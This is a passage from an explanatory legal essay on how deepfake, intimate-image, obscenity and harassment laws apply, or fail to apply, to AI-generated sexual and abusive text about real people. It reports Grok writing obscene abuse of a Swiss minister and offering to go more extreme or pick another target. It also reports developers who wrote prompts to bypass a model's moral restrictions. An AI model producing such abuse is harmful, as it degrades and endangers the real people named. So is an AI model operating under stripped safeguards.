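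The order is weak authority, however. It was temporary, and the judge made it after hearing the actress's side, when Google was the only defendant with lawyers present. He did not analyse the chatbot separately from the T-shirts and videos, or consider whether its replies were a form of fiction. He also ordered two government departments to have a list of web pages blocked within seven days. Blocking can work against a hosted chatbot, but not against an unrestricted model on a laptop, because the model runs without a web page.

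### Would a wider right restrict too much speech?

Legislators could extend publicity rights to written imitation and drop the commercial requirement. The professor would then have a clear claim, but so might a politician who appears in a satirical novel or a businessman who dislikes his biography. Stubbs points out that if people owned the events of their lives, even reporting news about them would be difficult. Written imitation is also an old form of satire, and readers can usually enjoy a fake presidential diary without thinking the president wrote it.

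Cruz raised similar worries about the NO FAKES Act, asking whether it might cover the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion. Blackburn answered that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline, Raw Story reported.

The bill's exclusions partly support her. They cover news, commentary, satire, parody and biographical works with some fictionalisation. But none applies when a replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. If Congress extended the same rule to text, a crude sexual parody like Hustler's fake advertisement about Jerry Falwell would lose statutory protection, and its publisher would have to rely on the First Amendment.

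The procedure could also discourage lawful speech. Under the U.S. Senate text, a platform that receives a valid notice must remove the material promptly to keep its protection from liability. To contest the removal, the uploader must supply contact details and a notarised signature, then wait at least 14 days, so an anonymous satirist would probably give up. The bill's penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false notices should deter some abuse, but a satirist would have to sue to collect it.

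Supporters of a wider right can reply that criticising the powerful does not require imitating a private woman to strangers. This is a good reply, but it justifies a much narrower rule than ownership of one's persona. A rule against bots that pose as a private person to other people, without her consent and in a way likely to endanger or seriously distress her, would have covered what Florence did. It would not restrict fan fiction or biography, and the victim would not have to present her complaint as one about a lost licence fee.

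## Do deepfake and intimate-image laws cover text?

Almost no deepfake or intimate-image laws cover text. The main American, British and European laws on sexual deepfakes apply to pictures and video, and in the EU to audio as well. They do not cover a written sexual story about a named person, however explicit it is. An Australian law on serious online abuse of adults and a Texas law on chatbots that imitate children do cover text.

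The incidents behind the recent laws mostly involved image tools that companies ran on their own servers. The US Senate voted on deepfakes in January 2026 in response to a flood of sexual images on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). But most of the laws' definitions depend on what someone made or shared, not on which system made it. A story from an unrestricted model on a laptop is therefore treated the same as one from a hosted chatbot, except under the few laws that bind toolmakers.

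### American federal law

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the forgery depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. They must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological or reputational harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor.

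Under the Take It Down Act, a digital forgery is an "intimate visual depiction" made with software that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 statute. That statute borrows its definition of "visual depiction" from child pornography law, where the term includes stored data that a computer can convert into an image.

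The hotel story about Marta Quell, the invented weather presenter, would almost certainly not count as data of this kind, even if a prosecutor argued that anyone can paste it into an image generator. Nobody could mistake a page of prose for a photograph of Quell, and the Act protects only people who appear in the depiction. A screenshot of a fake sexual chat wouldn't be covered either, because although it is an image, it doesn't show anybody's body.

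The criminal part of the Act covers text when it is a threat to publish a sexual forgery. Making such a threat to intimidate, extort or distress someone is an offence in itself, with a maximum sentence of 18 months when the target is an adult. Someone who emails Quell a threat to post a fake nude of her could go to prison for the email. Threatening to post the hotel story instead would not break this law, though it might break others.

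The Act also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement. The definition of a covered platform includes sites that mainly carry users' messages, so a forum full of written stories could easily be one. But a valid request must identify an intimate visual depiction. If somebody posts the hotel story with a fake nude as its illustration, Quell can get the picture taken down, but the forum may leave the story up.

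The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by mid-November, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026)). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House adjourns in December without voting.

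The bill would cover more conduct than the criminal law does, but it would not cover text. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, victims could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake without consent, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The bill would therefore apply to some people who make a deepfake but never show it to anyone. But the version that passed the Senate again requires something a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic visual depiction (U.S. Congress). The bill as introduced also defines an identifiable individual as someone whose body appears in the image (U.S. Congress).

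### Bans on nudification tools

Victims often cannot prove that anybody shared the images. MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Molly Kelley, who supported a Minnesota bill against "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. She said victims must provide proof of dissemination and "sometimes we just don't have it". A law against the tool avoids this problem because nobody has to prove that the image was shared. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a shift among American states from punishing users towards restricting tools.

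Minnesota's governor signed the bill on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Minnesota signed Act prohibiting access to nudification technology*, and it took effect on 1 August. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting people access, download or use it to nudify an image or video. The law applies only if the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person shown. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses.

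Under this law, a person can be identifiable from personal information displayed with an image, so a realistic nude with Quell's name under it could qualify even if her face were hard to make out. A story that named her without a picture would not qualify, because a name counts only when it accompanies an image.

The EU has instead added a ban to its AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the new wording. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to supply or use an AI system that generates "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban on supply applies if the system is intended to generate such material. It also applies if such output is foreseeable and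 reproducible without significant technical modification, and the supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

The words "similar material" leave some room to argue that the ban covers text. The European Parliament's earlier draft covered only realistic images or videos, according to Slaughter and May (2026), so the final law is deliberately broader. Even so, "similar material" probably does not include a realistic story. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which created the ban, realism concerns how credibly the material depicts someone's face, voice or body. A story describes a body without reproducing it. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version could settle whether such stories are covered.

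If a user gives a persona bot a copy of Quell's voice and has it act out a sexual scene, the recording may well fall under the European ban, but the same words shown as text would not. An unrestricted language model can write the script in either case, and a separate program can read it aloud.

The AI Act does regulate some generated text elsewhere. Its labelling rules for deepfakes cover only images, audio and video, but a separate rule requires people to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. That rule could apply to a website that publishes the false report about Quell's bribe, but not to a sexual story. A label would do little to satisfy her in either case.

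### British and EU offences for individuals

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 added offences of sharing an intimate photograph or film without consent and of threatening to share one. The offences cover computer-made images that appear to be photographs or films. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it, even if the creator never shows it to anyone.

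That makes the gap between images and text especially wide. In England, a viewer who generates a realistic nude of Quell at home commits a crime, even if he deletes it an hour later. If he generates the hotel story instead, he commits neither of these offences, even if he posts it.

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish, without consent, images, videos "or similar material" that make it appear as though someone is engaged in sexually explicit activities, if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. The directive's introduction gives photographs, videos and audio clips as examples, none of which resembles a story. As with the AI Act, a court could in theory stretch "similar material" to cover prose, but courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly.

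Another offence in the same directive does apply to text. It covers publishing someone's personal data in order to incite other people to cause them physical or serious psychological harm. This describes much of what James Florence did when his bots gave strangers a professor's address. The offence would not depend on the bots' sexual content.

### Two laws that do reach text

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 defines "material" to include text. Its adult cyber-abuse scheme covers material that targets a particular Australian adult if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that its author probably intended to cause serious physical or psychological harm, and would regard it, from the target's position, as menacing, harassing or offensive. The victim complains to the service first. If the service does not remove the material within 48 hours, the eSafety Commissioner, the national online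 safety regulator, can order it to do so, usually within a day.

This scheme could cover a violent sexual story that someone posts to torment a colleague. It would probably not cover an affectionate romance about a singer, because the author did not intend to hurt him. The threshold is also high in practice. In 2025 a tribunal overturned an order against an X post in which the Canadian activist Chris Elston attacked an Australian transgender man, because it was not convinced that Elston had intended to cause serious harm. Elston wrote the post himself, but the tests do not depend on who or what wrote the text.

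Australia's rules on intimate images, by contrast, cover only still and moving pictures and do not require victims to prove intent to harm. So even in a country that regulates abusive text, such text is considerably harder to remove than an intimate image.

A narrower provision in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids intentionally developing or distributing an AI system that holds text conversations simulating or describing sexual conduct while imitating a child under 18. The child need not be real. The provision could cover a persona bot of a 16-year-old classmate but not one of the professor. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the supplier 60 days to correct the problem.

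The table sets these laws side by side. The DEFIANCE Act is still a bill.

| Law | Material covered | Act prohibited | Who is bound | Text included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crimes | Real intimate images and realistic forgeries | Publishing online, or threatening to | Anyone who publishes or threatens | No, though a written threat to post an image counts |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Intimate images | Leaving them up 48 hours after a valid request | Platforms for users' content | No |
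| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Realistic sexual forgeries | Making, sharing, soliciting, or keeping to share | Individuals and others who do so | No |
| Minnesota nudification law | Realistic nude images and video | Offering or advertising the tool | Whoever owns, controls or promotes it | No |
| England and Wales | Images that look like photographs or film | Creating, requesting, sharing, threatening to share | Individuals | No |
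| EU directive, intimate material | Images, video "or similar material" | Publishing, or threatening to | Individuals, under national law | Probably not |
| EU AI Act ban | Realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" | Supplying or using the system | Providers and deployers | Probably not |
| Australian adult cyber-abuse scheme | Any material meant to cause serious harm | Ignoring a removal order | Services, hosts and the person who posted | Yes |
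| Texas chat provision | Sexual text conversation by a system imitating a child | Developing or distributing the system | Developers and distributors | Yes, but not for adults |

### Why legislators settled on images

Almost every definition includes realism. The findings in the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) describe deepfakes as realistic-looking synthetic images and videos, and the bill tests realism by comparing the fake with an authentic picture. This test has no obvious equivalent for a story, because an invented scene in a hotel can be plausible, but there is no real version it could be mistaken for. A fake diary or chat log is different, since people do write diaries and send messages. Legislators could have covered such forgeries without covering fiction, but they were responding to people whose faces had been put on naked bodies.

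Offences involving images are also easier to prove and police than those involving text. A jury can see whether a picture shows the complainant naked, but with a story it has to work out whether "Emma from work" is a particular Emma and whether the passage is sexual enough. The American removal duty also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Software can do this fairly well for pictures, but an unrestricted model can reword a story twenty times in a few minutes, and a search for identical copies would miss the new versions.

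Free speech is the other reason, particularly in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that American courts generally protect speech on matters of public concern more than speech on purely private ones, which helps explain why the Act excludes public matters. Courts have upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images partly because those images reveal something private. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law even under the strictest constitutional test.

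A forged nude reveals nothing true about the person it depicts, so objections to it have to rest on other harms, such as the false impression it gives. The hotel story, clearly labelled as fiction, neither reveals a fact about Quell nor makes anyone believe a false one, so a law against it couldn't be justified by exposure or deception.

European Union legislators made a similar calculation. In the regulation, they defend the ban as a justified limit on free expression partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. That defence would have been much harder to make if the ban had also covered written fiction.

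### What the laws ask of those who supply open models

None of the image laws makes the maker or host of a text model responsible for what the model writes about adults. The American and British offences apply to people who make or share the images. The removal duty applies to sites where the images appear. Even if a model host counts as a covered platform, that duty doesn't extend to a file of language-model weights, because the file is not an intimate image.

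Makers of open image models face more legal risk, because Minnesota's law covers software that people download and does not require that the software be designed for nudification. The law exempts tools that need a user's technical skill, which the Minnesota House Research Department (2026) summarises as including artistic skill or "substantial application of the technology". It is unclear whether installing an image model at home would count. The statute defines the skill in terms of directing, shaping or controlling the output, and typing a short prompt takes little such skill. A model host could also cite Section 230, which the law expressly leaves intact.

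The EU ban is the one most likely to affect people who release open models. Open-source systems are normally exempt from much of the AI Act, but not from its list of banned practices. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post for a Swedish digital rights group, distinguishes between a finished system and bare weights. Someone who alters a general image model and offers a complete tool for undressing people may fall under the ban, but it is not obvious that someone who only distributes the weights does. Under the regulation, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the system is distributed, with open-source releases given as an example.

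Some campaigners want this gap closed. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, although sexualised images were live for only eight. They recommend that the EU's rules also cover misuse of open-weight models. Their evidence covers pictures on publicly searchable websites, so it doesn't show how many politicians appear in generated stories.

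The EU ban may not apply to individuals who use such tools privately, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The ban on use applies to a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people using a system for purely personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law may still apply to them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* lists fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which are clearly aimed at businesses.

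Texas comes closest to regulating an open text model. Its chat provision covers anyone who distributes the system, and sharing a downloadable bot built to play a sexualised child would clearly violate it. It is harder to say whether sharing a general unrestricted model would. Such a model will play that role if a user asks, but the attorney general would have to prove that the person who shared it intended this, and they may not have. Correcting a violation within the 60 days allowed would also do little about existing copies.

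### Should these laws cover text?

Supporters of extending these laws to text can cite the professor's case. Image laws now address the doctored nude pictures that Florence posted of her, but not his written personas, which were arguably more dangerous. A prosecutor could still charge him with stalking, but someone who posted a single bot or story might not have done enough to face that charge. Defamation suits take years, and Section 230 usually protects the forum. A right to have the text removed within 48 hours would help most victims more than a lawsuit.

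They can also point to a clause in the DEFIANCE bill under which an image that looks real counts as a forgery even if a label identifies it as fake. If Congress thinks a picture that fools nobody injures a woman, it has accepted that deception is not the whole harm, and a labelled story might injure her in the same way. This argument is good but weaker than it seems, because anyone can crop the label off a realistic picture and have a convincing fake, while a story without its label is usually still recognisable as a story.

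The main difficulty with extending these laws to text is that much sexual writing about real people is true. A woman who publishes an account of being raped by a named man has written sexual text about an identifiable person without his consent. A law that simply added "text" to the existing definitions would let him demand that her account be removed. A consent rule works reasonably well for images because few people have a comparable need to publish a realistic nude of somebody else.

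Limiting the law to invented text would not solve this problem in practice. A man described in a woman's true account would say that she had invented it, and a platform would have two days to decide. A moderator can see whether a picture shows a naked body, but can't tell from a paragraph whether the events it describes happened. The Take It Down Act makes removal the safe choice, because a platform that takes material down in good faith is not liable even if the material turns out to be lawful. The Act gives the person who posted the material no procedure for objecting.

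Extending the Act's removal duty to text would also harm fan fiction. The Act covers nonprofits, so the volunteers who run AO3 could receive a removal demand for every explicit story about a member of a boy band. Most people would consider many of these stories harmless.

An offence of creating such text, like the English offence for intimate images, would be even worse. The argument that unshared text wrongs its subject is too weak to justify such an offence, and the police could rarely discover it without searching private devices.

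The Australian approach seems better because it depends on what a text was meant to do to a particular person, so it can cover a campaign of abusive stories without covering most novels, fan fiction or testimony. But intention is hard to prove, and a regulator with power over offensive speech will sometimes misuse that power, as Elston's supporters would say happened in his case. A country that copied the scheme could reduce the risk of misuse by limiting it to text that impersonates a private person, or that someone sends to her or her employer, and by letting authors contest removal. Even then, the regulator could act only on text that someone had posted or sent, and could not stop the model from generating more.

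## When does sexual text about a real person become a crime?

Sexual text about a real adult is seldom a crime if the writer keeps it private. In the United States and England, it usually becomes one when the writer threatens someone, targets the same person repeatedly or publishes something obscene. Some countries also punish insults, so a single vulgar post there can lead to prosecution.

In the two best-known cases, people wrote the stories themselves, long before chatbots could write them. The newest complaint concerns Grok, which a company runs on its own servers. Criminal courts mainly consider what a person sent or posted and what they meant by it, so the courts' tests should apply well to someone who has an unrestricted model write the same text. Those tests give much less guidance about the people who supply the model.

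### The Jake Baker case

On 9 January 1995 Jake Baker, a student at the University of Michigan, posted a story to a public Usenet group for sexual fiction. It described the torture, rape and murder of a woman, and he gave her a classmate's name. The FBI arrested him in February. He was detained for 29 days, until a psychological examination concluded that he was not dangerous, according to *Appeals court affirms dismissal of charges over violent e-mail* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1997).

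The story started the case, but the final charges did not include it, so no court decided whether posting it was a crime. The first indictment had one count, based on unspecified messages that presumably included the story, according to the trial judge's opinion, reprinted in Computer underground Digest (1995). In March prosecutors replaced that indictment with five counts based on private emails between Baker and a man in Canada who called himself Arthur Gonda.

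The five counts relied on a federal law against sending a threat to kidnap or injure someone across state or national borders. In the emails, the two men discussed wanting to hurt women and girls, and Baker described a way to abduct a student from his dormitory. Judge Avern Cohn dismissed all five counts in June 1995, holding that expressing a desire is not the same as threatening to act on it. In his opinion, excerpted in the Berkman Center for Internet & Society's *Violence Against Women on the Internet* (2002), Cohn required a clear statement that the writer intended to hurt a specific person or group. Most of the emails identified no such target. The dormitory email did, but Baker had described a method without saying that he would use it.

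In 1997 the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one in *United States v. Alkhabaz*, which uses Baker's legal surname. The majority avoided the free-speech question and interpreted the statute narrowly. It held that a threat must be a way of achieving something through intimidation, and said Baker and Gonda were building a friendship on shared fantasies.

Judge Robert Krupansky dissented. He pointed out that the statute covers "any threat" and does not mention a goal, and he thought a jury should have decided whether the emails were threats. He also described the story's effect on the classmate. A university investigator wrote that the classmate seemed to control herself "with great difficulty", and the university recommended counselling. A search of Baker's papers and computer files had found a second story with her real name and correct address.

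Krupansky's reading of the statute is probably closer to its words, but his account of the classmate's distress does not quite support the charges, which were based on emails that nobody had sent to her. Someone who types the same fantasies into an unrestricted model is even further from making a threat, because no other person receives them, as Gonda did.

In a later case, a jury convicted Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, of conspiracy to kidnap in 2013 after he and people he met on a fetish website discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2015 that the evidence was as consistent with fantasy as with a real plan.

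### When a story is a threat

The Supreme Court has since clarified what prosecutors must prove about the writer's state of mind. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado singer he had never met. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and others told her to die. The trial court considered only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted him of stalking.

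In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court set that conviction aside. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, which are serious expressions that the speaker means to commit violence. But the state must also prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and went ahead anyway.

Fiction is not automatically protected under this test. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of Franklin Jeffries, who had posted a song online about killing the judge in his custody dispute. The song format did not protect him because the song was about a real judge with an upcoming hearing.

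Suppose a viewer has an unrestricted model write a story in which he breaks into the house of Marta Quell, the invented weather presenter, and attacks her. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving a threat if he posted the story on a fiction site under the usual labels, but a jury could easily find one if he emailed it to her with a photograph of her front door. His prompt may also be evidence of intent if it asks for something that will frighten her. The prosecutors in Baker's case had no such record of why he chose his classmate's name.

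### R v Walker and the obscenity tests

Obscenity law can apply to text that contains no threat. In February 2008 police in England arrested Darryn Walker, a civil servant who had posted a 7,300-word story about the kidnap, sexual torture and murder of the pop group Girls Aloud. Prosecutors charged him under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. *Blogger who wrote about killing Girls Aloud cleared* (Hughes, 2009) called the case the first use of the Act against written material on the internet.

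Under the Act, a text is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it, so prosecutors had to say who those readers were. They had assumed that young fans looking for the band could easily come across the story. A computer expert for the defence reported that only people searching for that kind of material would find it, and the prosecution could not show otherwise. Index on Censorship's *Girls Aloud obscenity case dropped* (2009) quotes the Crown Prosecution Service's statement that there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction. Walker had already lost his job when the judge entered a formal verdict of not guilty in June 2009.

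Because the prosecution dropped the case, it set no precedent on whether the story was obscene. But it shows how much the English test depends on readers. Neither the singers' feelings nor the fact that they were real people mattered to whether the story was legally obscene. If Walker had generated the story on a laptop and kept it there, there would have been no readers for it to corrupt.

But he would not have needed many readers to commit an offence. In *R v Smith* (2012), which concerned typed fantasies about child abuse in a private online chat, the Court of Appeal held that sending an obscene text to one person can count as publishing it. As in defamation law, typing the text to a model presumably does not count as publishing it. Prosecutors' guidance since 2019 has also largely ruled out cases over lawful, consensual acts between adults when the likely audience is adult, so a prosecution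 over the hotel story about Quell would be unlikely.

Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene in the United States if an average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a shameful interest in sex, if it describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court held the same year that a book without pictures can be obscene. But it had already held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home.

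Prosecutors seldom bring obscenity cases over text about adults, and jurors might disagree about the value of almost any story. Obscenity law is also a poor way to protect the person described. A mildly sexual story could hurt Quell badly if everyone in her office recognised her in it, yet fall far short of the legal standard. An extreme story about an invented woman could meet that standard.

### Why repeated conduct is easier to prosecute

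The federal cyberstalking law comes closer to covering what victims complain about. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant used the internet or another electronic service to engage in a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose. He must have intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate a person, or to watch her for one of those purposes. His conduct must also have put her in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or have caused or been likely to cause substantial emotional distress. The text need not be obscene, and no single message has to be a threat.

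In *United States v. Yung* (2022), the Third Circuit upheld a conviction under this law. After a law school interview went badly, Ho Ka Terence Yung spent more than a year tormenting the interviewer, an alumnus. He wrote blog posts in the man's name that bragged about sexual crimes and placed advertisements that led strangers to contact the man's family for sex. The court upheld the conviction even though it read "harass" narrowly, so that intending only to annoy someone is not enough. Yung wrote the posts without AI, but an unrestricted model could have produced most of them.

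Repeated messages make a case easier to prosecute. A man who posts one story can say he never expected its subject to see it, but that is hard to believe once she has asked him to stop and he has opened a fifth account. Each new message is also evidence of what he meant by the earlier ones. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her separate opinion in *Counterman* that prosecuting repeated, unwanted contact raises fewer free-speech problems than punishing someone for the content of a single statement. James Florence, the professor's stalker, had created years of such evidence before he set up any chatbots.

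Other countries draw a similar line. England's harassment law requires conduct on at least two occasions. A Swiss court convicted a pensioner who sent the minister Albert Rösti four letters in five months, insulting him and wishing him dead (Kleinschmidt, 2026, *Rentner verurteilt*).

The American law has limits too. In 2011 a Maryland judge dismissed a cyberstalking charge against a man who had posted thousands of hostile tweets about a Buddhist leader, because she was a public figure and could have chosen not to read them. The law is also hard to apply to crowds. If each of the users who targeted Will Stancil made a single request to Grok, none of them may have engaged in the "course of conduct" the law requires. Privately generating a thousand stories about a woman doesn't obviously count either, unless the user means them to reach her.

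### The Keller-Sutter complaint

Swiss law makes a single insult a crime. On 10 March 2026 a user of X asked Grok in German for a vulgar "roast" of Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, who held the country's rotating presidency in 2025. Grok replied with obscene abuse of her and her work. Hirt and Luthi report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* that Grok then asked whether the user wanted something more extreme or another target. The user had deleted the exchange by 12 March and called it a "harmless technical exercise".

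Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint in Bern on 20 March, alleging defamation and insult by persons unknown, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Unlike defamation, insult can be pure abuse with no factual claim. It therefore avoids the main obstacle in an American defamation suit, which is that nobody takes a stream of obscenities as a statement of fact.

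The Bern prosecutor's office later confirmed that it had opened an investigation, as reported in Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. The office does not appear to have announced any charge by early December 2026, so the complaint has not yet resolved the legal question.

Critics object to a member of the government using criminal law this way. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher at Vanderbilt University, told Swissinfo that protection for offensive statements matters most when they concern politicians. In Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*, he also compares Keller-Sutter's complaint with Turkey's partial block on Grok after the chatbot produced insults about President Erdoğan. Her spokesperson replied that the post was not part of political debate and simply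 degraded a woman. Both points have force, but the offence also protects people who hold no office, such as teachers and shop assistants, who could file the same complaint and have fewer ways to answer back.

Germany also punishes insult, with a heavier range of penalties when the target is a leading politician. The justice ministers of the German states recommended abolishing the heavier range after a court fined a Facebook user for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz", roughly "lying Fritz", according to ntv's *Justizminister wollen Paragrafen zu Politikerbeleidigungen eindampfen* (2026). The decision is up to the federal parliament. England abolished criminal libel in 2010. Some American states still have criminal defamation laws, but those cover false statements of fact, and a prosecutor who used one against a crude joke about a politician would almost certainly lose.

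### Does the prompter or the operator answer?

The person who wrote the prompt is the easier one to prosecute. Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, thinks there is a good chance of prosecuting people who write such prompts, even if they delete the posts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues ‘misogynistic’ Grok*. The user in this case asked for vulgar abuse of a named woman on a public platform and got it. Even if Grok chose the words, he seems as responsible for them as someone who hires a singer to perform an obscene song about a neighbour.

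According to her spokesperson, Keller-Sutter also wants prosecutors to examine whether the people responsible at X knew, or even intended, that users could commit crimes with Grok when they made it available, or whether they neglected a duty of care. Under Swiss law, a person responsible for a publication who deliberately fails to prevent an offence can face up to three years in prison. But that rule normally applies only when the author cannot be identified or tried in Switzerland. The user is reportedly a Swiss pensioner who has spoken to a newspaper, so the rule may not apply here.

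Grok's offer to write something more extreme is the best evidence against the operator, because it makes the abuse look like a normal use of the product. But prosecutors would still have to connect the offer to a decision by a particular person. *KI ohne Verantwortung?* (Beck and Nussbaum, 2026) discusses a similar problem with Grok's sexualised images, and raises a question of responsibility when one platform controls how content is designed, generated and spread.

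No company has all that control over an unrestricted model running on a laptop, so even a ruling against X would do little to settle whether the model's developer or modifier is responsible. A ruling against the pensioner would apply almost directly to the user of an open model, because he posts the insult under his own account and is its author in the ordinary sense.

### Sexual text about minors

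Jurisdictions differ most over sexual text about children. American child pornography law covers only visual material, so prosecutors must prove that a written story is obscene. They sometimes succeed, as in 2021, when a Texas jury convicted Thomas Arthur, who ran a website of stories about child sexual abuse. The judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, and an appeals court later upheld most of the convictions. England's specific offences also concern images, so written stories fall under the Obscene Publications Act.

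Canada and Australia include written descriptions in their definitions of child abuse material, and neither requires a real victim. Possession can be a crime in Canada, but in *R v Sharpe* (2001) the Supreme Court made an exception for written work that someone creates alone and keeps strictly for himself. It is unclear whether a story from a language model qualifies, because the user may be the only person involved but did not write it. A Canadian who generates a sexual story about a real pupil would be taking a serious legal risk even if he never showed it to anyone.

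### A Chinese prosecution over AI chat

Chinese courts have gone furthest in holding providers criminally liable for sexual chat with an AI. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The app was a hosted service built on another company's model, and the court found that the developers had written instructions to bypass the model's moral restrictions. Investigators had sampled paying users' conversations and judged more than a quarter of the sample obscene.

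The developers appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. Their supporters argue that a conversation between one adult and a machine is private and spreads nothing to the public. The prosecution did not depend on whether the characters were real people, so it offers no particular protection to a celebrity or a colleague. Its reasoning could also apply to anyone in China who sells access to an unrestricted model for sexual role-play, though someone who runs the model at home and earns nothing from it is in a quite different position.

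### Which acts are criminal where

For a text about an adult, the answer depends mainly on what its author does after the model has written it.

| Act | United States | England and Wales | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing it and keeping it private | No | No | No |
| Posting it once | Rarely: only if it is obscene or a true threat | Possibly, if it is obscene, grossly offensive, or a knowing falsehood meant to harm | Possibly, as insult or defamation, if the subject complains |
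| Sending it to the subject | Yes if it is a threat, or obscene and meant to harass; repeated messages may be stalking | Often, if it is indecent or grossly offensive and meant to distress | Often, as insult or sexual harassment, if she complains |
| Impersonating the subject to others | Under some state laws if meant to harm; stalking if repeated | No general offence, but it can be part of stalking | Yes, if meant to harm her and she complains |

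The English rule on knowing falsehoods, in force since January 2024, is the one most likely to apply to the fake news report about Quell's bribe. A prosecutor would have to prove that the poster knew the report was false and meant it to cause real psychological or physical harm to someone likely to see it. The rule hardly fits a labelled sexual story, because such a story is not presented as fact.

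Impersonation laws are the most useful for victims of persona bots. California and Texas both make it a crime to impersonate a real person online in order to harm them, and Switzerland made identity misuse a crime in 2023. England's stalking law lists publishing material that purports to come from the victim as an example of stalking. None of these laws requires the impersonator to have written all of the text himself.

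But laws that require repeated acts are hard to apply to a bot. Its creator may spend ten minutes setting it up and never touch it again, while it invites one stranger after another to a woman's house. A prosecutor could argue that each conversation is a further act by the creator, or that leaving the bot online after learning of the visits shows a continuing purpose. The creator would answer that he acted only once. No court seems to have decided the question, and the court in Florence's case didn't have to because he pleaded guilty.

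## What have model hosts, chatbot services and publishers done about it?

Companies have done much more about fake images of real people than about text. Civitai removed tens of thousands of image models that imitated particular people. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but it enforces the ban unevenly and still offers thousands of general text models without safeguards. Chat services and websites can delete individual bots or posts, but they usually wait for a complaint.

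### Licences and training data

A developer can write a licence that forbids sexual content about real people, but it can't see whether people who download the model comply. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight video models in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The licences for five mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery. One of these, the licence for Stable Video Diffusion, had two sections prohibiting such imagery, but the model still made up about 46% of search results for the ten models on three sexual Reddit forums, compared with 24% on three ordinary ones. These figures cover all sexual video, not only video of real people.

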